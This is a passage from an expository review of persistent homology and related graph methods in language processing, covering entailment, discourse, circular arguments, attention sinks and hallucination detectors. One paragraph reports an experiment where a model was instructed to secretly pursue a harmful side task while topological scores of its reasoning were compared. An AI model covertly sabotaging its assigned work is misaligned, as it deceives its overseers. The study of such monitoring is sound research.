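| Negation | Two people fought him; neither ever fought him | 448 | 402 | 399 |
| Antonym | A religion holds hills sacred; it hates nature | 242 | 166 | 174 |
| Replacement | A union has 4,000 members in Canada; it has 100 | 174 | 78 | 80 |
| Switch | Kurdish forces beat extremist groups; the groups beat them | 10 | 1 | 2 |
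| Scope | Fun for adults and children; fun for only children | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Latent | Someone asks Czarek a question; nobody asked Czarek anything that day | 132 | 85 | 90 |

(The pairs add up to 1,018 because 18 of them have more than one label.)

Wu and colleagues conclude that topology is especially useful for latent and complex contradictions. For latent ones, BERT's score rose from 0.644 to 0.682, which is five more correct pairs out of 132. Even if the features corrected five mistakes and introduced none, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If the features also introduced mistakes, the evidence is weaker.

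The other two models also detected slightly more latent contradictions (CBOW went from 44 to 48 and ESIM from 79 to 82). This is mildly encouraging, but all three models used the same pairs and the same kind of features, so they aren't independent tests. BERT's gain on latent pairs was also only slightly larger than its gain on antonyms, at 3.8 percentage points compared with 3.3. The improvement on switches is a single pair, and switches are where a cloud without word order should help least.

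Across all the type labels, adding the features raised BERT's recall from about 72.7% to 74.1%, but in the main results recall fell on both full test sets. The gain may therefore be specific to these 1,000 pairs, so the evidence doesn't really support the claim about latent contradictions. The remaining effects are a small shift towards precision and a small gain for ESIM.

Some of that gain could come from how people wrote the sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) explain in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that crowd workers saw a first sentence and wrote one sentence that it entails, one that contradicts it and one that is neutral. A simple classifier given only the second sentence chose the correct label out of three for about 53% of MultiNLI, with negation as one of the clues. Bars that describe only the second sentence might therefore improve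 the score without any comparison between the two. Repeating the experiment with bars from the second sentence alone would show how much of the gain comes from this.

### Entailment between legal texts

Savle and colleagues worked on a task from COLIEE 2018, a competition in legal information extraction. Given a decision in one Canadian court case, a program has to find the paragraphs of another case that entail it. The data covered 181 cases with 8,794 candidate paragraphs, of which only 239 were correct answers. A program that rejected every paragraph would be right 97% of the time, so accuracy is not a useful measure of performance.

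They represented the texts with tf/idf, which gives a word a higher value the more often it occurs in a text and the fewer other texts contain it. They removed candidates that had little in common with the case, then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with and without the births and deaths of the topological features.

| Features | Precision | Recall | F-score |
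|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, relevance and tf/idf | 28.2% | 58.3% | 37.6% |
| The same, with topology | 30.7% | 72.5% | 43.0% |

Savle and colleagues tested their classifiers on cases they had set aside themselves, so the scores in the table can be fairly compared with each other but not with the best competition entry's F-score of 26%. The gain from adding topological features is much larger than any in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and it comes mostly from recall. Savle and colleagues report that the features reduced false positives, but the published percentages imply an increase. For every 100 correct paragraphs, the classifier found about 58 and raised 148 false alarms without topology, compared with about 73 found and 164 false alarms with it.

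The scores are probably based on few paragraphs as well. Savle and colleagues describe tenfold cross-validation but also a random sample of 22 cases set aside for evaluation. If the scores come from that sample, it contains only about 29 correct paragraphs, and the rise in recall means finding about four more of them. Random forest results also vary from run to run, and the paper reports no error bars.

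Text length could also affect the results. Savle and colleagues say the topological information comes from relationships between sentences, which suggests that each point in the cloud is a sentence. Their documents had about five sentences on average, so a typical barcode would have only four finite component bars and few loops, if any. The number of bars would mostly reflect the number of sentences. A longer paragraph may be more likely to contain the reasoning behind a decision, so adding sentence and word counts to the baseline would be a useful check.

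### Entailment has a direction

Contradiction is symmetric, because if A contradicts B then B contradicts A, but entailment has a direction. For example, "Fun for adults and children" entails "Fun for children", but not the reverse. The distances used to compute a barcode are symmetric, and Savle and colleagues answered "We don't know" when reviewers asked how such distances could help with a relation that has a direction.

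They suggest that the bars might indirectly measure how well the parts of two texts line up, or whether one text's features include the other's. They also speculate that topology's connections with intuitionistic logic (a form of logic without the rule that every statement is either true or false) could make topology a kind of approximate inference. That seems a stretch, because the connection with logic depends on the open sets of a space, whereas a barcode records pieces and holes.

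At least part of the puzzle has a simpler answer, because the classifier can treat the two texts differently. Savle and colleagues ran the software on the case text and on the paragraph, and the classifier's input identifies which bars belong to which, so the input isn't symmetric even though the distances within each text are. The classifier could learn, for example, that correct paragraphs tend to have longer bars than the decisions they support. The task also never tests the reverse direction, so a classifier could do well by finding related texts without detecting which one entails the other. Adding reversed pairs to the test would separate these two abilities.

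A larger problem is that separate barcodes don't record how two texts are related. If you replaced every word in the paragraph with an unrelated one but kept the distances the same, its barcode wouldn't change. Information about how the texts are related has to come from the other features.

A topological measure can also be asymmetric even when the distances are symmetric. The hallucination score of Bazarova and colleagues sets all distances within the prompt to zero and measures how far the answer is from it. Swapping the prompt and the answer generally gives a different number. Using a premise as the prompt and a conclusion as the answer would at least be a sensible way to look for entailment. Another option is to keep the directions of the links, as in *The Walk-Length Filtration for Persistent Homology on Weighted Directed Graphs* (2025).

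### Attention maps and newer models

No published study appears to have used barcodes of attention maps to detect contradiction or entailment between sentences. Uchendu and Le's survey, which covers work up to July 2025, lists attention-map studies of acceptability, authorship and several other tasks, but none of natural language inference.

This gap is surprising because BERT can read two sentences together, which produces attention maps with links between them. You could compare those links in contradictory and entailed pairs, with the same controls for length and simple attention statistics that the acceptability studies needed. Wu and colleagues used BERT in their experiment but added features of the word cloud to it.

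The closest recent work, *TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), uses the hidden states of eight open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to detect unclear or conflicting questions. It treats the hidden states of a prompt's tokens at one layer as a cloud of points and describes the cloud's barcode with seven numbers. A logistic regression classifier then sorts prompts into nine classes, one for clear prompts and eight for different problems. One of these problems is conflicting examples, and the classifier found all the prompts of that type with every model.

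The prompts behind this apparently perfect detection of contradiction are typically ambiguous, and no sentence in them contradicts another. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the collection they come from. A typical prompt gives examples of a rule without stating it: "The critic is in the restaurant" gets an X and "The butterfly is in the river" gets a Y. The task is then to label "The boar is in the theatre". The rule could be about humans or about indoor places, and the two readings give different answers.

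These prompts are also recognisable by their format, since most of the other classes contain ordinary questions and requests, such as "When did he land on the moon?" One of the seven numbers is the share of the total H0 bar length that belongs to the five longest bars. With bars of equal length, that share is 56% for ten tokens and 10% for fifty, so the classifier can use it to detect a long template without detecting any conflict. *CLAMBER* also includes 600 clear versions of these prompts, and telling them apart from the ambiguous ones would be a much better test. Across all clear prompts, the classifier recognised only 27% to 33%.

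Across all nine classes, a classifier using the seven numbers averaged an F-score of 39.4%, compared with 36.6% for one using seven individual neurons. Component features alone reached 36.5% and loop features alone 25.3%, so adding loop features improved classification overall, though not necessarily the detection of conflict.

Current inference systems do well without topological features, including some that use graphs. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) converted each sentence into a graph of simple facts, which, unlike a barcode, keeps the names of the things it connects. They gave only these graphs to a small language model, which classified 89.7% of pairs correctly on SNLI, another collection with the same three labels. The same model trained on the text scored 91.6%.

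## Do discourse and arguments have a shape that topology can find?

Discourse is the way sentences build on one another in a longer text, for example when one answers a question or returns to an earlier topic. A barcode of a word cloud ignores the order of the words, so researchers who study discourse usually add the order back. Most of their studies use word counts or fixed word vectors, so the results are about texts, even if a language model wrote them. The evidence about models comes from separate studies, which extract discourse trees from attention maps but don't compute barcodes.

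### Texts that return to an earlier theme

*Persistent Homology Tutorial* (Zhu, 2013) starts from the idea that good articles "tie back", as when a conclusion returns to the introduction. Zhu treats each sentence or paragraph as a point and measures how much any two differ in wording. Zhu then sets the distance between consecutive sentences to zero, which links the whole text into a chain before the filtration starts. If a later sentence resembles an earlier one, the edge between them closes part of the chain into a loop.

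"Itsy Bitsy Spider" is a simple example. The spider climbs the spout in lines 1 and 4, with rain in line 2 and sun in line 3. Suppose the distance between two lines is the square root of the summed squared differences in the count of each word. Lines 1 and 4 differ only in "water", "and" and "again", so they are √3, or about 1.73, apart. At that distance, the edge between them completes a ring of four lines. The ring fills in at 3.32, when lines 2 and 4 connect, so the rhyme has one loop bar from 1.73 to 3.32. Without the chain linking consecutive lines, there is no loop at any distance.

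"Row, Row, Row Your Boat" has no loop, because its four lines are all different. In "London Bridge", the line "My fair Lady" appears 12 times among the 48 lines, which gives 11 loops at distance zero.

Zhu argues that the method does more than count repetitions. A sentence repeated several times in a row adds no loops, because triangles fill the space between the copies. If a text drifts gradually from one topic to another and back, the barcode has a loop, even though each sentence resembles the one before it and merging similar neighbours would reduce the text to a single point.

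Zhu then compared 150 essays by children aged 9 to 12 with 48 essays by undergraduates. The children's essays averaged 11.6 sentences and the undergraduates' 25.8, so Zhu also tested the first 11 sentences of each undergraduate essay.

| Measure | Children | Undergraduates | Undergraduates, first 11 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays with at least one loop | 87% | 100% | 98% |
| Average number of loops | 3.0 | 17.6 | 3.9 |
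| Average distance at which the first loop forms | 1.35 | 1.27 | 1.38 |

Most of the difference in the number of loops comes from length, since shortening the undergraduate essays cuts the average from 17.6 to 3.9. The remaining difference of about one loop per essay is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the difference in when the first loop forms is not. Length may still explain part of the difference in the first row. The children's essays vary in length, while most of the shortened ones presumably have 11 sentences. A loop needs at least four points, so a very short essay can't have one.

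Zhu says that simpler features, such as word usage, would probably be enough to separate the two groups, and doesn't claim that topology is the best method. The experiment is better evidence that loops capture something about how people write than that they are needed to tell the groups apart.

In *Semantic Topology*, Scalvini and Mashaghi (2025) used the same idea of recurring themes without persistent homology. They linked similar sentences in news articles and recorded how the links were arranged. Two links can follow one another, one can enclose the other, or they can cross, as when an article alternates between two topics. After matching the articles for length, they found that true news had more enclosed links than fake news and fewer that followed one another, in both datasets. The differences were very small, and Scalvini and Mashaghi say the method needs more work before it can detect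 fake news.

### Can a circular argument produce a circle?

A circular argument uses its conclusion as one of its premises. Tymochko, New and colleagues (2020), in *Argumentative Topology*, asked whether this kind of circle could appear as a loop in a barcode. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace each word with its word vector.
2. Multiply every vector with the same random vector (a dot product), which gives one number per word.
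3. Plot each number against the number two words later, so that the nth point is (z(n), z(n + 2)).
4. Compute the barcode of these points.

Steps 3 and 4 come from the study of physical systems that change over time. If you measure the position of a swinging pendulum at regular intervals and plot each value against a later one, the points trace a closed curve. Floris Takens proved that, under certain conditions, such a plot preserves the topology of the underlying system. It is much less clear whether a two-sentence argument meets those conditions.

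Tymochko and colleagues compared three short texts: a valid argument, a circular one and some unrelated sentences. With Word2Vec word vectors, the circular argument had an additional, longer-lasting loop, and the unrelated sentences had a few loops. With GloVe vectors, the valid and circular arguments each had two loops, which lasted slightly longer in the circular one, and the unrelated sentences had many. With FastText vectors, none of the texts had significant loops. Tymochko and colleagues conclude that topological circles can be detected in circular logic, but they call the work a proof of concept, and only one of the three sets of vectors clearly supports the claim.

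Their own examples show why a loop in the data need not be a loop in the logic. Let A stand for "there is no way they can win" and B for "they do not have enough support". The two arguments are then:

- Valid: A if B. B, so A.
- Circular: A because B. B because A.

Both texts have the same 28 words in the same order, except for the two connecting words. Step 3 turns each text into 26 points, and the 22 that don't involve a connecting word are identical in the two texts. Any difference between the barcodes has to come from the other four points, whose positions depend on how the random vector affects "if", "so" and "because". Both texts also begin and end with A, so the path of points returns to its starting place in both the valid and the circular argument. The repetition that could create a loop is in the wording, which is nearly the same whether or not the reasoning is circular.

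Zadrozny (2021), in *A Note on Argumentative Topology*, rebuilt the method and tested it on these texts and several new ones, using GloVe vectors of 50, 100, 200 and 300 dimensions. Changing the random vector or the size of the word vectors changed the loops for the same circular argument. A circular argument about a rowing crew, rephrased with less repetition, could produce a pattern like the one expected of random text. The unrelated sentences could produce anything from virtually no loops to fairly strong ones.

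The reconstruction isn't exact, because Zadrozny's published code replaces each coordinate with its absolute value, a step missing from the original description. This folds the cloud of points wherever a coordinate is negative, which could create or remove loops. But the original method also relies on a random vector, and its result would be convincing only if it held for many such vectors.

Zadrozny concludes that nobody has yet found a topological circle in a circular argument, but still considers a connection between topology and logic plausible. A proper test would need a large collection of circular and non-circular arguments, and Zadrozny doubted that one existed. It should include circular arguments that never repeat their wording and valid ones that do, so that a method can't succeed just by detecting repetition.

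### Words that share a sentence

Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, use a method that needs no word vectors. They remove common words from a text, then build a network of the remaining words one sentence at a time, connecting all the words in each sentence and filling in the space between them. The filtration therefore follows the order of the sentences instead of a distance.

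Their example is a short argument about odd numbers. The first sentence connects "odd" and "square", the second "square" and "remainder", and the third "odd" and "remainder". The three words now form an empty triangle, so a loop begins at sentence 3. The fourth sentence uses all three words together, which fills the triangle and ends the loop.

Kapulkin and Kershaw suggest that good reasoning tends to work this way, by combining ideas that have already been used in pairs. It should therefore leave fewer loops open, and for less time. Zhu reads loops in nearly the opposite way, expecting older writers to have more of them. The two views are compatible because a loop in Zhu's method is a return to an earlier theme, while a loop here is a set of ideas not yet brought together in the text.

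A text's score is the total length of its loop bars, measured in sentences, divided by the average total for 200 shuffled versions. Each shuffled version mixes up the sentence lengths and distributes the words over the sentences at random. A score below 1 means simpler topology than chance would produce.

The first experiment used 24 texts from each of four genres in Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and cut every text to 300 sentences.

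| Genre | Median score | Middle half of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.537 | 0.482 to 0.626 |
| Argumentative philosophy | 0.674 | 0.617 to 0.754 |
| History | 0.730 | 0.681 to 0.811 |
| Short stories | 0.872 | 0.816 to 0.889 |

The order fits the hypothesis, but the gap between philosophy and history is small. A randomly chosen philosophy text scores lower than a randomly chosen history text 67% of the time, while a mathematics text does so 93% of the time. The gap between the two reasoning genres, mathematics and philosophy, is more than twice the gap between philosophy and history, so something other than the amount of reasoning probably affects the score.

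One candidate is repetitive vocabulary. Mathematical texts tend to use a limited set of terms in fixed combinations, and shuffling breaks up these combinations. In the extreme case, a text that only repeats one sentence never forms a loop and gets a perfect score of 0, although it contains no reasoning.

The second experiment compared 135 mathematics papers written by OpenAI's models with human papers from top journals in the same fields, with each pair cut to the same number of sentences. The human paper scored lower in 126 pairs, and the median score was 0.583 for the human papers and 0.722 for the AI papers. This large, consistent difference may reflect editing and writing style as much as reasoning, because papers in top journals have usually gone through several rounds of revision. Comparing the AI papers with first drafts by human authors would be a fairer test.

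The other two experiments used reasoning that language models wrote while working on a task. Among 48 open models solving 30 competition problems, more capable models tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.444 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Kapulkin and Kershaw used the first 100 sentences of each solution and discarded shorter solutions, so if a model solves easy problems briefly, its median score mostly reflects harder ones.

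In the last experiment, a DeepSeek model carried out 26 simulated tasks, with and without instructions to secretly pursue a harmful side task. The average score was 0.363 without the side task and 0.449 with it, and it was higher with the side task in 19 of the 26 tasks. But a second task also adds a second topic with its own vocabulary, which might itself raise the score. Adding a harmless side task instead would show whether the higher score has anything to do with sabotage or concealment.

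Kapulkin and Kershaw acknowledge that genre, vocabulary and editing may contribute to their results, and that none of the experiments measures the quality of reasoning directly. They present the link between reasoning and simple topology as a statistical tendency, not as a way to judge an individual text. Even the experiments on model-written reasoning analyse only the written text, so they don't show what happened in the model's attention maps or hidden states.

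In *Story Trees*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) represented each sentence of a document as a vector and used persistent homology to arrange the sentences in a hierarchy. The hierarchy is easier to read than a barcode and helps to pick out the main parts of a story. They demonstrated the method by selecting sentences from news stories as summaries.

### Discourse trees from attention maps

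Linguists also describe discourse with trees. The units are usually clauses, and a link connects, for example, a question to its answer. To get such a tree from a model, researchers average one head's attention weights between the tokens of each pair of units, then find the tree with the highest total attention. This tree is similar to the spanning tree that determines the H0 bars.

Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, did this for BERT and the encoder of BART, an encoder-decoder model. Many documents were too long for the models, so they ran each model on overlapping windows and averaged the attention weights. The table gives the percentage of units attached to the correct unit, using each model's best head. The test documents were 38 newspaper articles and 20 texts from a collection with 12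 genres.

| Source of the tree | Newspaper articles | Mixed genres |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| Chain linking each unit to the next | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| BART | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| BERT | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 41.8 | 43.3 |
| Parser trained on discourse trees | 71.2 | 56.7 |

BERT's best head beats the chain by 4.9 and 3.5 points, while BART's barely beats it. Huber and Carenini found that the models' trees largely resembled the chain, which they consider a possible weakness. For grammar, too, trees from single heads were only slightly better than linking neighbours. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI, the collection of contradictory and entailed pairs, moved BERT's trees further from the correct ones.

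The models did better on a different kind of tree, which groups neighbouring units into successively larger blocks. BERT's best head scored 35.7 on the newspaper articles, compared with 9.3 for a simple tree that always branches to the right. But BERT with random weights scored 25.5, so most of that lead comes from the way the method builds trees, and the 10-point lead over random weights better measures what BERT learned. The heads that did well stayed largely the same after fine-tuning on different tasks, which suggests that pretraining produced most of this structure.

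Li, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, tested BART's encoder on chats between players of an online game. They removed all links to later messages, since a speaker can't respond to something nobody has said yet. They also fine-tuned BART to put shuffled dialogues from the same collection back in order, a task that needs no discourse labels. Attaching every unit to the previous one gives an F-score of 56.8, and the best parser trained on labelled dialogues gets 73.8.

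| How they chose the head | BART | BART trained to order dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| One head for all dialogues, without labels | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| One head per dialogue, without labels | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| One head, using 50 labelled dialogues | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| Best possible single head | 57.6 | 59.5 |

Without labels, the best result is 0.4 points above the simple baseline, or four to five more correct links out of about 1,100. With 50 labelled dialogues, the gain is 2.5 points. Even the best possible head scores far below the trained parser, so no single head contains most of the discourse structure in a form this method can extract.

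Part of the problem is that the method can't produce crossing links or attach a unit to more than one earlier unit. On the 48 dialogues whose correct trees have neither, the ordering model scored 68.1 with labelled selection, compared with 62.0 for the baseline.

The overall scores also don't show that the models can find some links between units that aren't neighbours, which the baseline never can. The ordering model found about 20% of these links, and 44% of those it proposed were correct. BART without the extra training did almost as well, at 20% and 41%, so its attention maps contain some information about long-distance discourse links. Links across six or more units were very hard for all the models.

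To choose heads without labels, Li and colleagues compute the average strength of the links in each head's tree and prefer the head with the highest average. This average is close to the barcode measure 1 − H0M, calculated on clauses instead of tokens. The heads it selected for use on all dialogues were among the best 10% for each model but were never the best. Strong links may therefore help to find heads that follow discourse, though a head that only attends to the previous unit would also have strong links. That could be one reason why the selected heads score almost the same as the baseline.

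## Do the methods work on the decoder models in use now?

The acceptability and minimal-pair studies described so far all use encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R), while current chatbots run on decoders. Researchers have applied topological and related graph methods to the attention maps of decoders with up to 32 billion parameters, but mostly to detect hallucinations. It is therefore unclear whether the grammar results carry over to decoders, and there are reasons to expect they won't without some changes to the method.

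### What H0M measures in a decoder

Half of a decoder's attention map is empty, so the maximum rule copies the other half into it. The attention sink matters more. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SLASH the Sink* that decoders give a large share of their attention to the first token, partly because every row of the map has to add up to 1.

Here is an invented map for "John sang beautifully", with a start marker as the first token:

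| From \ to | Start | John | sang | beautifully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | | |
| John | 0.80 | 0.20 | | |
| sang | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| beautifully | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The three strongest links all go to the start marker, so the spanning tree is a star around it. The H0 bars have lengths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and H0M is 0.3. If "sang" gave no attention to "John" and 0.4 to itself, H0M would still be 0.3.

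This always happens when every later token gives more than half of its attention to the first one, because no other link can then be as strong. If s(i) is the weight that token i gives to the first token, then

H0M = 1 − (s(2) + s(3) + … + s(n)) / (n − 1)

So H0M measures only the average strength of the sink. When the sink is weaker, some words join the tree through other words, and H0M reflects both the sink's strength and the attention between words. BERT heads that attend mostly to [SEP] have a similar problem.

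The loop bars are no more useful. In a star, both ends of any new link already connect to the first token, so the link completes a triangle that fills immediately. A filtration that fills triangles therefore has no loop bars of non-zero length, however the words attend to each other.

Masking also changes the minimal-pair test. In "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and its unacceptable version with "disgusts", a decoder processes "These casseroles" before it reaches the verb, so only the map's rows for the verb and the tokens after it can differ between the two sentences. If both trees are stars, the H0M rule picks the sentence in which those few tokens attend more to the start marker. In BERT, the verb can affect every row because every token can attend to it.

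One remedy would be to delete the first token and rescale each row to add up to 1. In the example, the link from "sang" to "John" becomes 0.75 and the link from "beautifully" to "sang" becomes 0.67, so the tree now consists of links between words. But if a token gives 99% of its attention to the sink, rescaling multiplies the remaining 1%, which may be noise, by 100.

### Structure behind the sink

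Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the attention that doesn't go to the sink can contain real structure. They gave decoders a network written as a list of links, such as (0,1) (0,3) (2,3), and looked at how the tokens in the list attended to each other. In some heads in the middle layers, tokens attended to other tokens from links with the same starting node. This produced a sawtooth pattern in the attention map, alongside a much stronger sink.

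They also worked out how the sink could hide this structure. Suppose every token gives a share λ of its attention to the first token. The first token then contributes the same vector to every output, so the difference between any two tokens' outputs is only 1 − λ times what it would be without the sink. Their method, SLASH, multiplies the sink's weight by γ < 1 and redistributes the freed attention among the other tokens in proportion to their weights. With λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, the differences become about 2.2 times as large.

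SLASH raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on nine kinds of network problem from 28.2% to 35.2%, and that of Qwen3-8B from 17.4% to 36.7%. It hardly changed the accuracy of models already fine-tuned on such problems. Liu and colleagues chose γ separately for each model and task, using 100 examples.

Some gains on the second set of tasks, yes-or-no questions about molecules, probably have little to do with structure. With SLASH, Qwen3-8B went from 0.3% to 67.0% on one task. Guessing would beat 0.3%, so without SLASH the model may mostly have failed to give a valid answer. Three other models scored exactly 93.2% on the same task with and without SLASH, and a fourth scored 6.8%. You would expect these scores if the three always gave one answer and the fourth always gave the other.

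"Structure" here means the links in a network, not grammar. The test closest to grammar asked models to judge the sentiment of sentences supplied with their syntax trees. SLASH lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 63.8% to 58.3% and raised Qwen3-8B's from 51.3% to 61.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends more on the words' meaning than on the tree. A more direct test of grammar would reduce the attention sink in the same way and compare the remaining links with parses.

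The sink is also useful to the model, so it is safer to remove it from the map than from the model. When Liu and colleagues applied SLASH to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on one type of network problem fell to 0.8%, compared with 54.7% when they applied it to only selected layers. A topological study can delete the first token from a copy of the map without affecting the model.

### Links between an answer and its prompt

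Bazarova and colleagues' hallucination score is the length of the links that connect an answer to its prompt, divided by the number of answer tokens so that long answers don't automatically score higher. They use a small labelled sample to choose the heads where hallucinated answers score furthest above correct ones, then average the score over those heads.

They tested the method on five models against eight baselines. Some baselines use the model's output probabilities, some use its internal states, and others generate further answers and check whether they agree. The table gives the AUROC on two sets of reading questions (CoQA and SQuAD) and one of summaries (XSum). Each cell shows the topological method's AUROC first and the best baseline's second.

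| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.89, 0.86 | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.66, 0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90, 0.76 | 0.87, 0.75 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.92, 0.77 | 0.88, 0.78 | 0.66, 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84, 0.91 | 0.87, 0.84 | 0.65, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79, 0.85 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.69 |

On the three older models, the topological score beats the best baseline in eight of nine comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it does so in only two of six. This is a demanding test, because the best baseline varies between comparisons and no single baseline does well in all of them. Still, the results suggest that the advantage may be smaller on newer models.

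Bazarova and colleagues also trained classifiers on different features of all the heads, which allows a more direct comparison with the features used for grammar. The "standard topological" features include the sum of the bar lengths and the average number of links per token, both taken from the 2021 work on BERT.

| Features | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B, CoQA |
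|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard topological | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Attention entropy | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Attention to the first token | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Links from answer to prompt | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The standard features do worse than plain entropy on Mistral-7B and better on Llama-2-7B, so they have no consistent advantage over a simple statistic. The links from answer to prompt do much better on both models. The improvement seems to come from separating the prompt from the answer, which an ordinary barcode does not do.

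In another experiment, Bazarova and colleagues replaced their score with the length of the spanning tree of the whole text, the sum of its H0 bars. The AUROC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.60 and 0.75 on CoQA, and to below 0.4 on MS MARCO, a set of longer answers. They had expected the links within the prompt to be mostly noise for this task, even though those links can reflect grammar and meaning. Good performance on this task is therefore little evidence that the tree captures syntax.

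The score seems to reflect, at least in part, whether the model found something in the prompt to copy. Many of the selected heads are among the model's strongest copying heads, which match the current pattern to an earlier occurrence and attend to the first token if there is none. The four strongest copying heads, chosen without hallucination labels, still reached 0.89 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B and 0.77 with Mistral-7B.

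The attention sink complicates this explanation because the first token belongs to the prompt, so a strong link to it counts as a strong link to the source. Hallucinated answers can score higher only if their links to the first token are weaker than correct answers' links to relevant words. Deleting the first token before computing the score would show whether the sink helps or hinders the score.

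### Links that last through several layers

In their zigzag barcodes, Samaga and colleagues kept the strongest 10% of the weights in each layer and ignored loops that lasted fewer than five layers. Their average scores over five runs are lower than the best-run scores given earlier:

| Model and question set | Best run | Average of five runs | Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Open | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
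| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.539 |

On average, the barcodes do worse than the eigenvalues on NQ-Open for both models. Their lead on TruthfulQA shrinks but remains.

The barcodes also did better than LLM-Check, the other attention-based baseline, on two collections with human labels. On a set of Wikipedia-style passages, their five-run average was about 0.79 for each of three models, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for LLM-Check. On news summaries written by Llama-2-7B, barcodes from Llama-2-7B itself scored 0.734, those from Llama-2-13B scored 0.729, and those from Mistral-7B scored 0.745. LLM-Check scored between 0.54 and 0.60.

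The results for the summaries count slightly against the idea behind the method, that hallucinations leave traces in the reasoning of the model that produces them. Two models that only read the summaries gave equally good barcodes. The signal may therefore come from the text, and length is an obvious candidate. A summary counts as hallucinated if any part of it is wrong, so a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. The method also keeps a fixed 10% of the weights, so the number of links grows with the square of the text's length, and the number of loops grows too. Samaga and colleagues report no baseline that uses length alone.

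Their barcodes also have a simpler interpretation if the sink is strong. If every token's link to the first token is among the strongest 10% in every layer, any other link closes exactly one loop through the first token, and that loop lasts as long as the link does. The barcode would then just list how many layers each of those links lasts, which you could compute without homology.

In the paper's own comparison, barcodes computed separately for each layer gave a clearly worse F-score than the zigzag version, so knowing which links last from layer to layer does seem to help. Comparing the zigzag version with a plain count of how many layers each link lasts would be a fairer test of whether the loops matter.

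### Curvature and bottlenecks

In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) analyzed attention graphs using Forman-Ricci curvature, a graph version of a measure from geometry. Each link's score rises with the total strength of the links from its two tokens and falls with a penalty for each of their other links. They interpret a low score as a bottleneck, a link that much of the information has to pass through.

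Hallucinated answers to NQ-Open questions tended to have lower curvature than correct ones in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. In Llama and Mistral, they also had lower curvature in most heads of the other late layers.

Curvature is slow to compute, so the detector itself doesn't use it. It uses two cheaper measures, attention entropy and what Jalilifard and colleagues call outgoingness. The outgoingness of a link adds up the attention that its two tokens, u and v, give to other tokens. Since every row sums to 1, that is

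outgoingness(u, v) = 2 − a(u, u) − a(v, v)

The detector therefore depends on how much tokens attend to themselves and how evenly they spread their attention. These are two of the four plain statistics that AlMarri compared with H0 features on CoLA, so the detector's success is little evidence for or against persistent homology.

A linear classifier on these features had the highest AUROC in 13 of 16 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature, with scores from 0.735 to 0.853. The baselines were Laplacian eigenvalues and EigenScore, which compares several answers to the same question. Five of the 13 wins were by about half a percentage point or less.

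The pattern behind the scores varies between models. In Llama and Mistral, attention was more diffuse in hallucinated answers than in correct ones. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, it was about equally concentrated in both, but tokens in hallucinated answers attended more to themselves. If even this coarse difference changes between model families, there is little reason to assume that a topological sign of grammar found in BERT will hold in decoders generally.

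The result for Llama is also hard to reconcile with the bottleneck explanation. Jalilifard and colleagues show that the curvature penalty is smallest when attention is evenly spread, so more diffuse attention should mean higher curvature. But hallucinated answers had more diffuse attention and lower curvature. Both would be expected if the hallucinated answers were longer, because in a longer text attention can spread over more tokens and the penalty includes more links. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish bottlenecks from attention sinks or from gaps in the model's knowledge.

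Their baseline scores show how much these comparisons depend on the labels. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, they report 0.783 and 0.805 for the Laplacian eigenvalues at two temperatures, while Samaga and colleagues got 0.589. Samaga and colleagues used a different model to label the answers, and very few of their answers were labelled correct. On TruthfulQA, the zigzag method therefore beat an unusually weak result for that baseline.

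### The cost of attention maps

Companies don't release the attention maps of the strongest commercial models, so outside researchers can only test open models. Even for open models, storing the maps takes a lot of space. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 maps for every text. For a text of 6,942 tokens, those maps have about 49 billion entries in total, half of them empty.

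Modern software such as FlashAttention computes attention in small blocks and never stores a full map. Liu and colleagues had to turn it off to apply SLASH, which raised the memory needed for a 6,942-token text from 13.3 to 36.1 gigabytes. The extra memory wouldn't be a problem for the short sentences in CoLA or BLiMP, but it limits work on discourse, where the texts are long.

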